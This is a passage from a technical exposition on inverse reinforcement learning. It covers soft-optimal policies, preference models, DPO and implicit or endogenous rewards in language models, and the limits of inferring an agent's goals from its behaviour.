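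Estimated advantages have errors, so the highest estimate in a state is rarely exactly zero. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, an agent that uses them as rewards and avoids ending the episode for 1,000 steps collects an extra 100. If the rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, an undiscounted agent can repeat that loop forever. If they add up to less than zero around every loop, the agent ends the episode even when it should continue.

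The 2023 paper tests this prediction in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treats the estimated advantage as a reward with one that takes the action with the highest estimate. Their performance differed in only 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of them. The researchers also extended the compared segments to include steps after the end of an episode, where the true reward is zero. This moved the highest estimates closer to zero but did not fully remove the bias.

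Even when the estimates are exact, predictions that use the fitted function as a reward can be wrong after the dynamics change. For a soft-optimal agent, the function is λ log π plus a constant, so an analyst who uses it as a reward will predict the old policy π under any new dynamics, as in the broken switch example.

The opposite mistake can make the policy itself wrong. Suppose a person compares options by their summed rewards, and an analyst applies Contrastive Preference Learning to one-step choices between actions in the same state. With the state-only reward, both actions in A have zero reward, so the person chooses each equally often. The fitted policy then gives each action in A probability 0.5, whereas the soft-optimal policy moves to B with probability 0.8.

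### What comparisons add to a policy

Suppose an observer already knows a soft-optimal policy and its temperature, and therefore knows the reward up to the function v. If people sum discounted rewards and the dynamics are deterministic, the score of a segment of k steps is

R(σ) = λ Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) + v(start) − γᵏ v(end).

When two segments have the same start, end and length, the v terms cancel and the comparison contains nothing new about v. When their starts or ends differ, the log-odds of the choice usually give a linear equation for v. For example, a person who compares switching from A with staying there prefers the switch with log-odds of

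log 4 − ½(v(B) − v(A)).

These are also the agent's log-odds of choosing the broken switch, because only the immediate rewards matter in both cases. Asking about one pair of segments often enough to estimate the preference probability can therefore replace an assumption about the reward. Comparisons between segments of equal length still can't determine a constant added to v, because it cancels, but the constant doesn't affect the policy in an endless world.

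The main formula in Hejna and Sadigh's paper sums rewards without a discount, although the Q-function has one. The sum therefore contains a term (1 − γ)v(s) for each intermediate state s, so comparing two segments can constrain v even when they have the same endpoints. For example, suppose one segment switches from A to B and then stays in B, while another stays in A and then switches to B. The first segment's sum minus the second's is log 4 with discounting, but log 4 + ½(v(B) − v(A)) without it.

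Under the regret model, a segment's score is λ Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t). This does not contain v, so all rewards in a shaping class predict the same choices, wherever the segments start or end. Someone who already knows the policy can learn only the ratio of the temperature to the noise in people's choices from such comparisons. For someone who doesn't know the policy, the comparisons can substitute for demonstrations.

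Knox and colleagues (2022) call a model "identifiable" if its choices reveal the set of optimal policies, which is much less than revealing the reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable in this sense and that the summed-reward model is not always identifiable, so their result only seems to contradict the conclusion above. They describe three cases in which choices based on summed rewards don't reveal even the set of optimal policies.

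- **Choices without noise:** Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. People who always pick the higher sum rank winning above safety and safety above losing. They would do the same if the prize were 11, which would make the gamble worth taking.
- **Episodes that can end at different times:** A cost of 1 per step makes an agent hurry to its goal, and a reward of 1 per step makes it avoid the goal. The two differ by a constant, so they predict the same choices between equally long segments.
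- **One-step segments with an unknown discount:** The sum contains only one reward, so the choices say nothing about how much the future matters.

Outside these cases, summed-reward choices can reveal differences within a shaping class that regret-based choices never reveal.

### Which model fits people?

The 2022 paper tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited online. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards stated in dollars, and then compared pairs of short trips. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the choices people made. Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

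A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the trip that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Policies learned with the regret model were also more often near-optimal when the data contained few choices. However, the researchers had taught the participants the task and excluded those who understood it poorly, so people who cannot tell a good position from a bad one may judge differently.

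Contrastive Preference Learning has mixed results on human choices. It scored 109.1 on the hopper's partly expert data, against 88.6 for the method that learns a reward first, but only 48.3 against 71.6 on the walker's replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker choices do not follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance.

Later work has relied on the regret model more than it has tested it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on Contrastive Preference Learning and cites earlier criticism of summed rewards. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the summed-reward and regret models, whose score uses a version of the Q-function. It assumes that people understand where the policy under evaluation will lead, but not that they know the optimal policy. The choice of model again affects what can be learned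 from comparisons. If people added the discounted optimal value of the end state to the summed reward, v(end) would cancel and v(start) would remain, so only comparisons between segments with different start states would constrain v.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites the 2022 data in favour of regret, but also proposes training procedures and interfaces that lead people to judge according to a preference model the designer chooses. A designer who needs only a policy would naturally choose regret. To learn a reward that still applies after the dynamics change, the designer would have to get people to judge only the rewards within each segment, which the 2022 participants did not do on their own.

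## Language-model probabilities as rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model acts as a soft-optimal agent, these probabilities determine a reward up to potential shaping. Researchers have used this fact to train models on human preferences without a reward model and to compute rewards from models trained only to imitate text.

### Writing as a series of decisions

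When a model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action appends one token until an end marker. The next state is certain and there is usually no discount, so at λ = 1 a soft-optimal model satisfies the same equation as in Ziebart's path model from 2008:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s).

The values again cancel along the way. If R(y) is the total reward of a response y to a prompt x, then

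log π(y|x) = R(y) − V(x), with V(x) = log Σ exp R(y), summed over all responses.

Suppose a model completes the prompt "17 + 25 =" with two digits and an end marker. It receives a reward of log 91, or 4.511, at the end marker if the answer is 42, and 0 for any other answer. After a first digit of 4, the exponentials of the ten possible rewards sum to 91 + 9 = 100. After any other first digit, they sum to 10. The total over all first digits is 100 + 9 × 10 = 190, so the model writes 42 with probability 91/190, or 0.479. The table gives the log-probability of each token in three answers.

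| Answer | First digit | Second digit | End marker | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.642 | −0.094 | 0 | −0.736 | 4.511 |
| 43 | −0.642 | −4.605 | 0 | −5.247 | 0 |
| 52 | −2.944 | −2.303 | 0 | −5.247 | 0 |

The totals rank answers to the same prompt correctly. The totals for 42 and 43 differ by 4.511, which equals the difference in their rewards, and the two wrong answers have equal totals.

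Log-probabilities can't be used to compare the rewards of answers to different prompts, because V(x) differs between prompts. Suppose another prompt asks for any two digits, and all 100 answers earn log 91. Each then has a log-probability of −4.605. This is far below the log-probability of the answer 42 in the table, which earns the same reward, and only slightly above that of a wrong answer to the sum. Correcting for this requires V(x), which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

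A single token can have a low log-probability either because it is a mistake or because the model had many equally good options. In the answer 43, the second digit is a mistake. Writing 3 reduces the soft value from log 100 to zero, so the digit has a very low log-probability, even though the model receives no reward before the end marker in any answer. The second digit of 52 also has a low log-probability, but it isn't a mistake. The first digit had already made the answer wrong, so the model chose evenly among ten equally good digits.

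The probabilities would also be the same if the reward of 4.511 came from writing the 2 after the 4 instead of from ending the answer. They determine the total reward of each response, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Developers rarely train a model on a reward alone. They usually start from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned to write fluently, and subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This is the same as giving an entropy bonus of weight β and an extra reward of β log π_ref for each token. With this extra reward, the equation for a single token becomes

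β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s),

and over a whole response the log-ratios again add up to R(y) − V(x).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this sum as the score in the Bradley–Terry model of human choices. An annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, so V(x) cancels. Training adjusts the model until the log-ratios predict the annotators' choices. This trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

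The implicit reward measures how much training has raised the probability of a response, rather than how probable the response is. Suppose the correct answer is 42, and the reference model writes 42 with probability 0.2 and 43 with probability 0.5. Training changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 for 42 and log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for 43. The implicit reward is higher for the correct answer, but the model is still more likely to write the wrong one.

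The 2023 derivation treated a whole response as a single action, so it gave no meaning to a single token's log-ratio. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same training objective from the token-level equation. They also proved that the log-ratios can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish, provided that the comparisons are between complete responses to the same prompt. Rewards that differ by potential shaping predict the same choices, so one set of log-ratios can represent the whole shaping class without changing those predictions.

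The paper's claim of a one-to-one correspondence between token-level rewards and soft-optimal Q-functions is a separate result, and it does not pair rewards with policies. The appendix restates it "for a fixed policy", but the proof uses the optimal value of each state and never fixes a policy, so the result concerns the optimal inverse operator T*, not the operator T^π of *IQ-Learn*.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from the one-to-one claim that a language model is always the soft-optimal Q-function of some reward. This is true even of a network with random weights, so it doesn't answer the useful question of whether training has made the reward resemble what people want.

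The researchers tested this informally with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios fell at both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the annotators had only ever compared whole summaries. This is possible because, by the equation, enough comparisons of whole responses determine the probability of each response, and these determine the probability of each token. A low log-ratio marks the point where the summary's prospects got worse. A few hand-picked examples don't show how reliably this happens.

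The same paper explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less probable. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the model changes. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so it typically writes those responses, and their probability must fall on average. The probability of the rejected responses can fall further, so the margin between the two still grows. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the lost probability moves to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

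### An arbitrary constant in the logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward can be found without human comparisons, in a model that has only learned to predict text. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and applies a softmax to obtain probabilities. The paper treats the logits as soft Q-values and applies T* to them to obtain what it calls the endogenous reward. The reward of a token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position.

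The justification is that IQ-Learn's offline objective, without its penalty on rewards, is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The logits of a model that maximises the likelihood of its training text therefore solve this inverse reinforcement learning problem.

Many other logits satisfy the training objective equally well, because adding a constant c(s) to all the logits in a state s changes the reward only by potential shaping, c(s) − c(s'). In the arithmetic example, adding 5 to all ten logits after the first digit, 4, lowers the reward for writing the 4 by 5 and raises the reward for the next digit by 5, but does not change the model's behavior. A token's reward computed from raw logits therefore depends on constants that the training objective does not determine.

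If one adds up the rewards of a response without weights, these constants cancel except the one for the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues prove their main accuracy result for such sums. If the people who wrote the training text chose responses soft-optimally, and the model's log-probabilities are wrong by at most ε per token, then the preferences predicted by the reward differ from the true ones by at most λHε/2 in total variation distance for responses of H tokens. With λ = 1, H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.5. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for long responses unless the model is extremely accurate.

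The experiments, however, use weighted sums. On most tasks, the weight of the reward falls by 5% with each token, so the first 14 tokens carry about half of the total weight. On the main benchmark, it falls by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03. With unequal weights, the constants no longer cancel. Adding 5 to the logits after the digit 4 changes the weighted total by −5 + 0.95 × 5 = −0.25 for every answer that starts with 4 and leaves other answers unchanged. The ranking of responses can therefore depend on the arbitrary constants. In a real network, these constants come from the initial parameters and the details of training. They might carry useful information, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

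Using log-probabilities instead of logits removes the arbitrary constants. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) do this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to IQ-Learn with no discount and no penalty on rewards, then drop the value terms and use log π as the basis of the reward. When they restored the values computed from the logits, the trained model did worse in all twelve comparisons, by between 1.8 and 8.9 percentage points. They attribute this to noise in the values, which makes the rewards harder to learn from.

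*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023), an earlier method that treats logits as soft Q-values, instead trains the constants. Its loss contains a nonlinear function of the logit minus γ times the next state's soft value, so adding a constant to the logits in one state changes the loss. As in IQ-Learn, the choice of penalty then determines which reward in the shaping class the method learns.

Cundy and Ermon aimed to improve generated text rather than learn a reward. A model that makes an error with probability ε at each token stays within familiar text for n tokens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 0.37 for ε = 0.01 and n = 100. Like behavioral cloning, likelihood training doesn't teach the model how to recover from an error. Their method also trains on the model's own text and adds a backspace action for deleting bad tokens. They report better text generation and arithmetic than with likelihood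 training.

### Why the recovered reward should change nothing

A reward recovered from a model belongs to the shaping class of log π, so exact training on it with the same entropy weight would return the original model, just as it would return the clone in Watson and colleagues' method. Any real improvement must therefore come from something other than this exact training.

In Li, Xu and colleagues' theorem about further training, the new policy differs from the original because it maximizes reward without an entropy bonus, which would reward randomness. Without discounting, the total reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant, so the new policy always writes the most probable response. Their experiment penalized departures from the original model with a weight of 0.01. With that penalty, undiscounted rewards and exact training, the new probability of each response would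 be proportional to the 101st power of the old one.

Less extreme sharpening also has a large effect. Halving the entropy weight squares each response's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the arithmetic example, this raises the probability of 42 from 0.479 to 0.988. Sampling each token at half the usual temperature would raise it only to 0.916, because that sharpens the choice of first digit without accounting for the probabilities of the digits that could follow. Sharpening helps here because the correct answer is the most common one. A model that wrote 32 half the time and 42 less often would learn to always write 32.

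The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on problems from a 2024 competition to 10.7 points on the Minerva benchmark. The team compared the trained model only with the original. Comparing it with a search for the original model's most probable responses would have shown how much of the gain was sharpening.

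Rafailov and colleagues ran such a search on their DPO-trained summariser. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with those that human raters had preferred, and the model's win rate rose by 10 to 15% with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell again. The most probable response is the best one only to the extent that the implicit reward is accurate, and a more thorough search finds more of the reward's errors.

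Li, Xu and colleagues give a different explanation for the gain. They bound how far a model's true reward falls below that of the people it imitates, and the bound grows as H²ε for the original model but only as Hε for the retrained one. They conclude that reinforcement learning corrects errors that build up over a long response. But this comparison leaves out the entropy bonus, and when it is included, the original model's bound is also linear in H.

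1. The demonstrators are soft-optimal, so R(y) = λ log π_E(y|x) + V(x), where π_E is their policy.
2. The original model π̂ has a soft value of E[R(y) − λ log π̂(y|x)], averaged over its own responses. Substituting for R(y) gives V(x) − λ KL(π̂‖π_E).
3. The log-probabilities of a response under the two policies differ by at most Hε, so the divergence is at most Hε and the shortfall at most λHε.

The quadratic term therefore comes from judging a model by a criterion it wasn't trained for. Both bounds are upper limits, so a higher bound does not imply a minimum loss for any one model.

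The same paper acknowledges that repeating the procedure would achieve nothing, because the retrained model is already optimal for its own reward. It also warns that a model's reward could favor factual errors or harmful biases that the model learned from its training text.

### Gains from outside the model

The gain in *Beyond Imitation* depends on an earlier version of the model. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example responses and saved a copy of each halfway through. Their reward for a token is log π − log π_half, where π is the fully trained model and π_half is the saved copy. Subtracting log π_half is not potential shaping, so this reward is outside the fine-tuned model's shaping class, and training on it can change the model.

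If a penalty of weight κ keeps the new model close to the fine-tuned one, the best policy is proportional to

π(y|x) × (π(y|x)/π_half(y|x))^(1/κ).

Training thus continues in the direction of the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose that during that half the probability of 42 rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability of 32 fell from 0.5 to 0.4, and the probabilities of all other answers stayed the same. With κ = 1, further training would change the probabilities of 42 and 32 to 0.60 and 0.31. This helps if fine-tuning was moving the model in the right direction but had not gone far enough.

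GPT-4o compared the new models' responses with those of the fine-tuned models. The table shows the new models' win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model | Log-ratio to the saved copy | Value terms put back | Log π alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
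| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

Training on log π alone made every model worse on this benchmark. It also made them worse on the other two sets of prompts, except for one win rate of 50.6%. Li, Vu and colleagues explain that log-probabilities are never positive, so a model can raise its total by writing less. Sharpening has the same flaw in any task where the most probable response is short. The saved copy assigns similarly low log-probabilities to long responses, so subtracting them removes most of the bias.

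Results were best with a copy saved about halfway through training. An earlier copy makes the rewards larger and noisier, while a later one is so similar to the final model that little signal remains. Results were also best without discounting, although Li, Xu and colleagues chose to discount.

Giving the whole reward at the end of a response, instead of token by token, usually produced smaller gains. On a set of general instructions, Mistral's win rate fell from 61.0% to 46.6%. Both methods give each response the same total reward, so they have the same best policy. Token-level rewards make that policy easier to find because they show which later rewards a token could have influenced.

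The paper also proves that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, which measures the curvature of the penalty on rewards. This is meant to show that the recovered reward is at least as reliable as the model. But ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so μ is zero and the bound does not apply.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object to endogenous rewards because these rewards measure how likely a step of reasoning is, not whether the step is sound. Their method samples several answers to each question and keeps those that pass a check on the final result. It then builds a consensus distribution from the remaining answers, giving more weight to the more probable ones, and adds a shaping term to the endogenous reward. The potential for this term is the soft value minus β times the divergence between the current model and the consensus.

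When one writes out the sum, the soft values cancel, leaving

λ log π(a|s) + β(D(s) − γD(s')),

where D(s) is the divergence in state s. The arbitrary constants in the logits disappear with the soft values. If the divergences were held fixed, however, the remaining term would also be potential shaping, and a soft-optimal agent would again return to the original model. The divergences do change during training, and the method has two further sources of change. Its update uses the highest next Q-value instead of the log-sum-exp, which drops the entropy bonus, and a separate loss pulls the model's logits towards those of the answers that passed the check. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. Since only the checked answers contribute to the consensus, the check is a more plausible source of new information than the reward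 formula.

One can also use the token-level equation in reverse, to train probabilities from estimated values. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) divide a solution into steps and estimate the value of each partial solution with a tree search, which explores many continuations and records how often they reach the correct answer. They then train the model so that β log(π/π_ref) for each step matches the step's reward plus the resulting change in value, which raises the probability of steps that make success more likely.

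After three rounds of training on 10,000 problems each, Llama3-8B-Instruct solved 80.6% of a set of primary-school mathematics problems, up from 74.6%. On a harder set, it improved from 22.5% to 26.5%. The training used the correct final answers but no worked solutions. The gain here comes from those supplied answers, since the values depend on them and the equation only converts the values into targets for the model.

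### Implicit and separately trained rewards

A reward can also be useful for ranking responses, even if training on it would change nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They computed their endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly, where chance is 50%.

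| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking the same model to judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Tulu 2, trained with DPO, 13B | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

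The endogenous reward has the highest average only because of its chat score. The Skywork model did better on maths, code and safety. The lead of 0.1 points means little, especially as the researchers weighted tokens differently for this benchmark than for their other tests. They also took the reward from an instruction-tuned model. Developers often train such models on human preferences, so the result does not show that predicting text is enough to produce a good reward.

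A user can change the reward by changing the prompt, whereas a conventional reward model would need retraining. In a test with preferences from different fields, instructions to answer as an academic led to 76.9% accuracy on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment preferences. Instructions for entertainment led to 30.4% accuracy on academic preferences and 72.1% on entertainment preferences.

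The DPO-trained model ranked fewer pairs correctly than the separately trained reward models, and on hard pairs it did much worse than chance. The models differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table whether DPO itself is responsible. Rafailov and colleagues mention that DPO models had done well on another benchmark, RewardBench, at classifying responses to reasoning problems. *AgentRM* (2025) compares ways of choosing among the actions of language-model agents. There, a separately trained reward model did better than both an implicit reward and a language model acting as judge.

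Theory also gives a reason to expect implicit rewards to generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the rewards of others. In a simplified setting where only the final layer is trained, the effect of one token on another is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on which tokens they are and the probabilities the model assigns them. Training on one response may therefore have little effect on the reward of another that has the same meaning but uses different words.

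Suppose annotators prefer the answer "Yes" to "No", each answer is a single token, and a training step on this comparison changes only the logits of those two tokens, raising "Yes" and lowering "No". The step then does not improve how the implicit reward ranks "Correct" and "Wrong". A separate reward model scores the whole answer. If its network represents "Correct" much as it represents "Yes", and "Wrong" much as it represents "No", training on the same comparison also raises its score for "Correct" relative to "Wrong". In practice, training changes all the layers of a language model, which lets it share some information between words with similar meanings, so the difference between the two kinds of reward should be smaller than in this example.

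## What the relation says about an agent's goals

Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, even a language model with random weights. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, λ log π is always such a reward. Because every such policy has one, the existence of the reward is no evidence that an agent pursues anything. This triviality argument doesn't make the inferred reward useless, but evidence for a goal has to come from something other than the reward's existence.

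### A coin, a thermostat and a forgetful translator

For the coin-tosser in the two-state world, log π is a constant reward, which fits the natural view that this agent wants nothing. But the shaping class of log π also contains the reward that gives 1.653 for leaving B and −1.347 for moving from A to B, which would mean that the agent has strong likes and dislikes.

A thermostat controls the heater in a room that can be cold, comfortable or hot. Each hour, the room warms by one level if the heater is on, unless it is already hot, and cools by one level if the heater is off, unless it is already cold. Because of a faulty contact, the thermostat turns the heater on with probability 0.9 in a cold room, 0.5 in a comfortable one and 0.1 in a hot one. With γ = ½ and λ = 1, this policy is soft-optimal for a reward that depends only on the state of the room and is log 405, or 6.004, higher when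 the room is comfortable than when it is cold or hot. This reward looks like a goal of keeping the room comfortable, although the thermostat has only a sensor and a switch and does no planning.

The third agent is the translator with a consistent bias. Each morning she forgets that working will leave her tired, so she considers only today's reward. She works with probability 10/11 when rested and 1/2 when tired. Suppose an analyst knows that resting earns her nothing, but assumes that she plans soft-optimally. The formula for the shaping class then gives a reward for working of 3.155 when she is rested and 0.852 when she is tired. The true rewards are 2.303 and 0, so the analyst mistakes the effect of her forgetfulness for an extra reward of 0.852 for each day she works.

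The inferred reward reproduces the translator's behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't describe what she is trying to achieve. The equations that connect policies, Q-functions and rewards support claims about an agent's goals only if the agent plans the way the equations assume. Otherwise, they support only the claim that a reward reproduces the agent's behaviour. An assistant that relied on the inferred reward would find nothing to correct in the translator's schedule, whereas one that knew her true reward would remind her to rest.

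### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how it plans. They describe the agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner, which maps any reward to a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

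Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because p can return π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. The earlier results narrow the reward down to a shaping class only because they fix the planner in advance.

Watching the agent in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but not the ambiguity between its reward and how it pursues that reward. For example, the two-state agent that chooses B with probability 0.8 is soft-optimal for a reward of 2.773 in B and zero in A. An agent with the opposite reward, 2.773 in A and zero in B, has the same policy if it believes that the stay action moves it and the switch action keeps it in place. In A it usually picks switch to remain there, and in B it usually picks stay to leave. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this with a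 planner −p that does with R what p would do with −R, so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment.

This matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper that knows nothing about which reward is true. Whatever policy the helper follows, for some reward it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

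### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then consider three pairs that fit any deterministic policy but tell the observer nothing about the agent's goals:

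- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for the rest
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action that π takes and 0 for the rest

The greedy pair is the deterministic counterpart of using log π as a reward, because in both cases the reward is a copy of the policy. All three pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

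1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits π. A short program can apply p to R and output π.
2. Another short program can turn π into any of the three pairs in the list.
3. Each of these pairs is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most a constant c, which covers the two short programs.

The same reasoning applies to the pair (−p, −R), since adding two minus signs takes very little code. A preference for simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person's reward from its negative. The size of c depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that represents the true pair with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation and finding a maximum have short programs.

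The shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour may represent her goals somewhere, but its length doesn't indicate which part of it is the goal. The planner in the first pair can contain that whole program, including any goals it represents, and still be paired with a reward of zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these three. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of many biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone presents the question differently. This claim is the weakest part of the case, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

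Other measures of simplicity also fail. Counting the program's running time leaves the first pair nearly as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not work either, because in each of the three pairs either the planner or the reward is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another elsewhere.

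Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Soft optimality is one such assumption.

### When the assumed model is wrong

The observer has to assume some planner, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, treats this question in general. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the one the agent uses. The observer sees the policy g(r), where r is the agent's reward, and finds a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). The assumption is harmless if every such r̂ ranks all policies by expected discounted reward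 in the same order as r does.

By this standard, an observer who assumes soft optimality can be wrong about the temperature and nothing else. If the true temperature is λ and the observer assumes λ̂, the formula for the shaping class gives

r̂ = (λ̂/λ) r + potential shaping.

Neither multiplying a reward by a positive number nor shaping it changes the order of the policies, so r̂ orders them as the true reward does. This holds even if the temperature depends on the reward, for instance because the agent is more careful when more is at stake. But the scale of r̂ is still wrong, so predictions of how the agent will respond to a known extra reward will be wrong.

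An equivalent theorem holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, which apply the softmax to ordinary Q-values and so ignore future entropy. If an analyst mistakes one kind of agent for the other, the guarantee no longer holds, but the inferred rewards may still be close to the true ones. For example, if the translator were Boltzmann-rational and the analyst assumed soft optimality, the inferred rewards would be 2.210 for working rested and −0.093 for working tired, compared with true values of 2.303 and 0.

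An observer who needs only the optimal policies, rather than the full ranking, can tolerate more error about how the agent chooses actions. Assuming Boltzmann rationality then still leads to the right optimal policies if the agent gives every action a positive probability and its most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. If the observer instead assumes perfect optimality, no error in that assumption is harmless.

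The theorems about the discount and the dynamics allow much less error. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

| What the observer assumes | Guarantee for the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| λ̂ ≠ λ | Correct order of all policies |
| γ̂ ≠ γ, however close | No guarantee of correct optimal policies, or of a distance below 0.5 |
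| P̂ ≠ P, however close | No guarantee of correct optimal policies, or of a distance below 0.5 |

The result for the discount requires only that the agent's actions have some effect on the next state. Both results apply to optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents.

A small error in the discount can have such a large effect because the function v is free. Suppose the true discount is 0.5, but an observer of the 0.8 policy assumes 0.49. Every reward of the form log π + v(s) − 0.49E[v(s')] then appears to explain the policy. Rewriting it with the true discount gives

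log π + 0.01E[v(s')] + v(s) − 0.5E[v(s')].

The last two terms are shaping terms, so they don't change which policy is best. But if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −1000, the second term is a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in B. The best policy under this reward always goes to A, the state that the observed agent usually avoids.

To reach this conclusion, the observer has to accept rewards in the hundreds as the explanation for an 80–20 preference. A normalisation can rule out such large rewards. Under the state-only normalisation, the same mistake about the discount changes the inferred advantage of B from 2.773 to 2.829, an error of 2%. The theorems therefore describe the worst reward that the data allow, and a method that penalises large rewards or uses an anchor may do much better. However, the normalisation is also an assumption about the agent and may be wrong.

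Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. The paper proves this for every planner whose policy varies continuously with the reward. If the two-state agent earned 0.01 for each step in B and nothing in A, it would choose B with probability 0.50125. With a reward of −0.01, the probability would be 0.49875. The two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, but an observer would need hundreds of thousands of choices to tell them apart. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice. The problem is less serious for an agent with strong preferences.

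### Preferences that change with time

Every model so far discounts exponentially, so each extra day of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It multiplies a reward delayed by time t by 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

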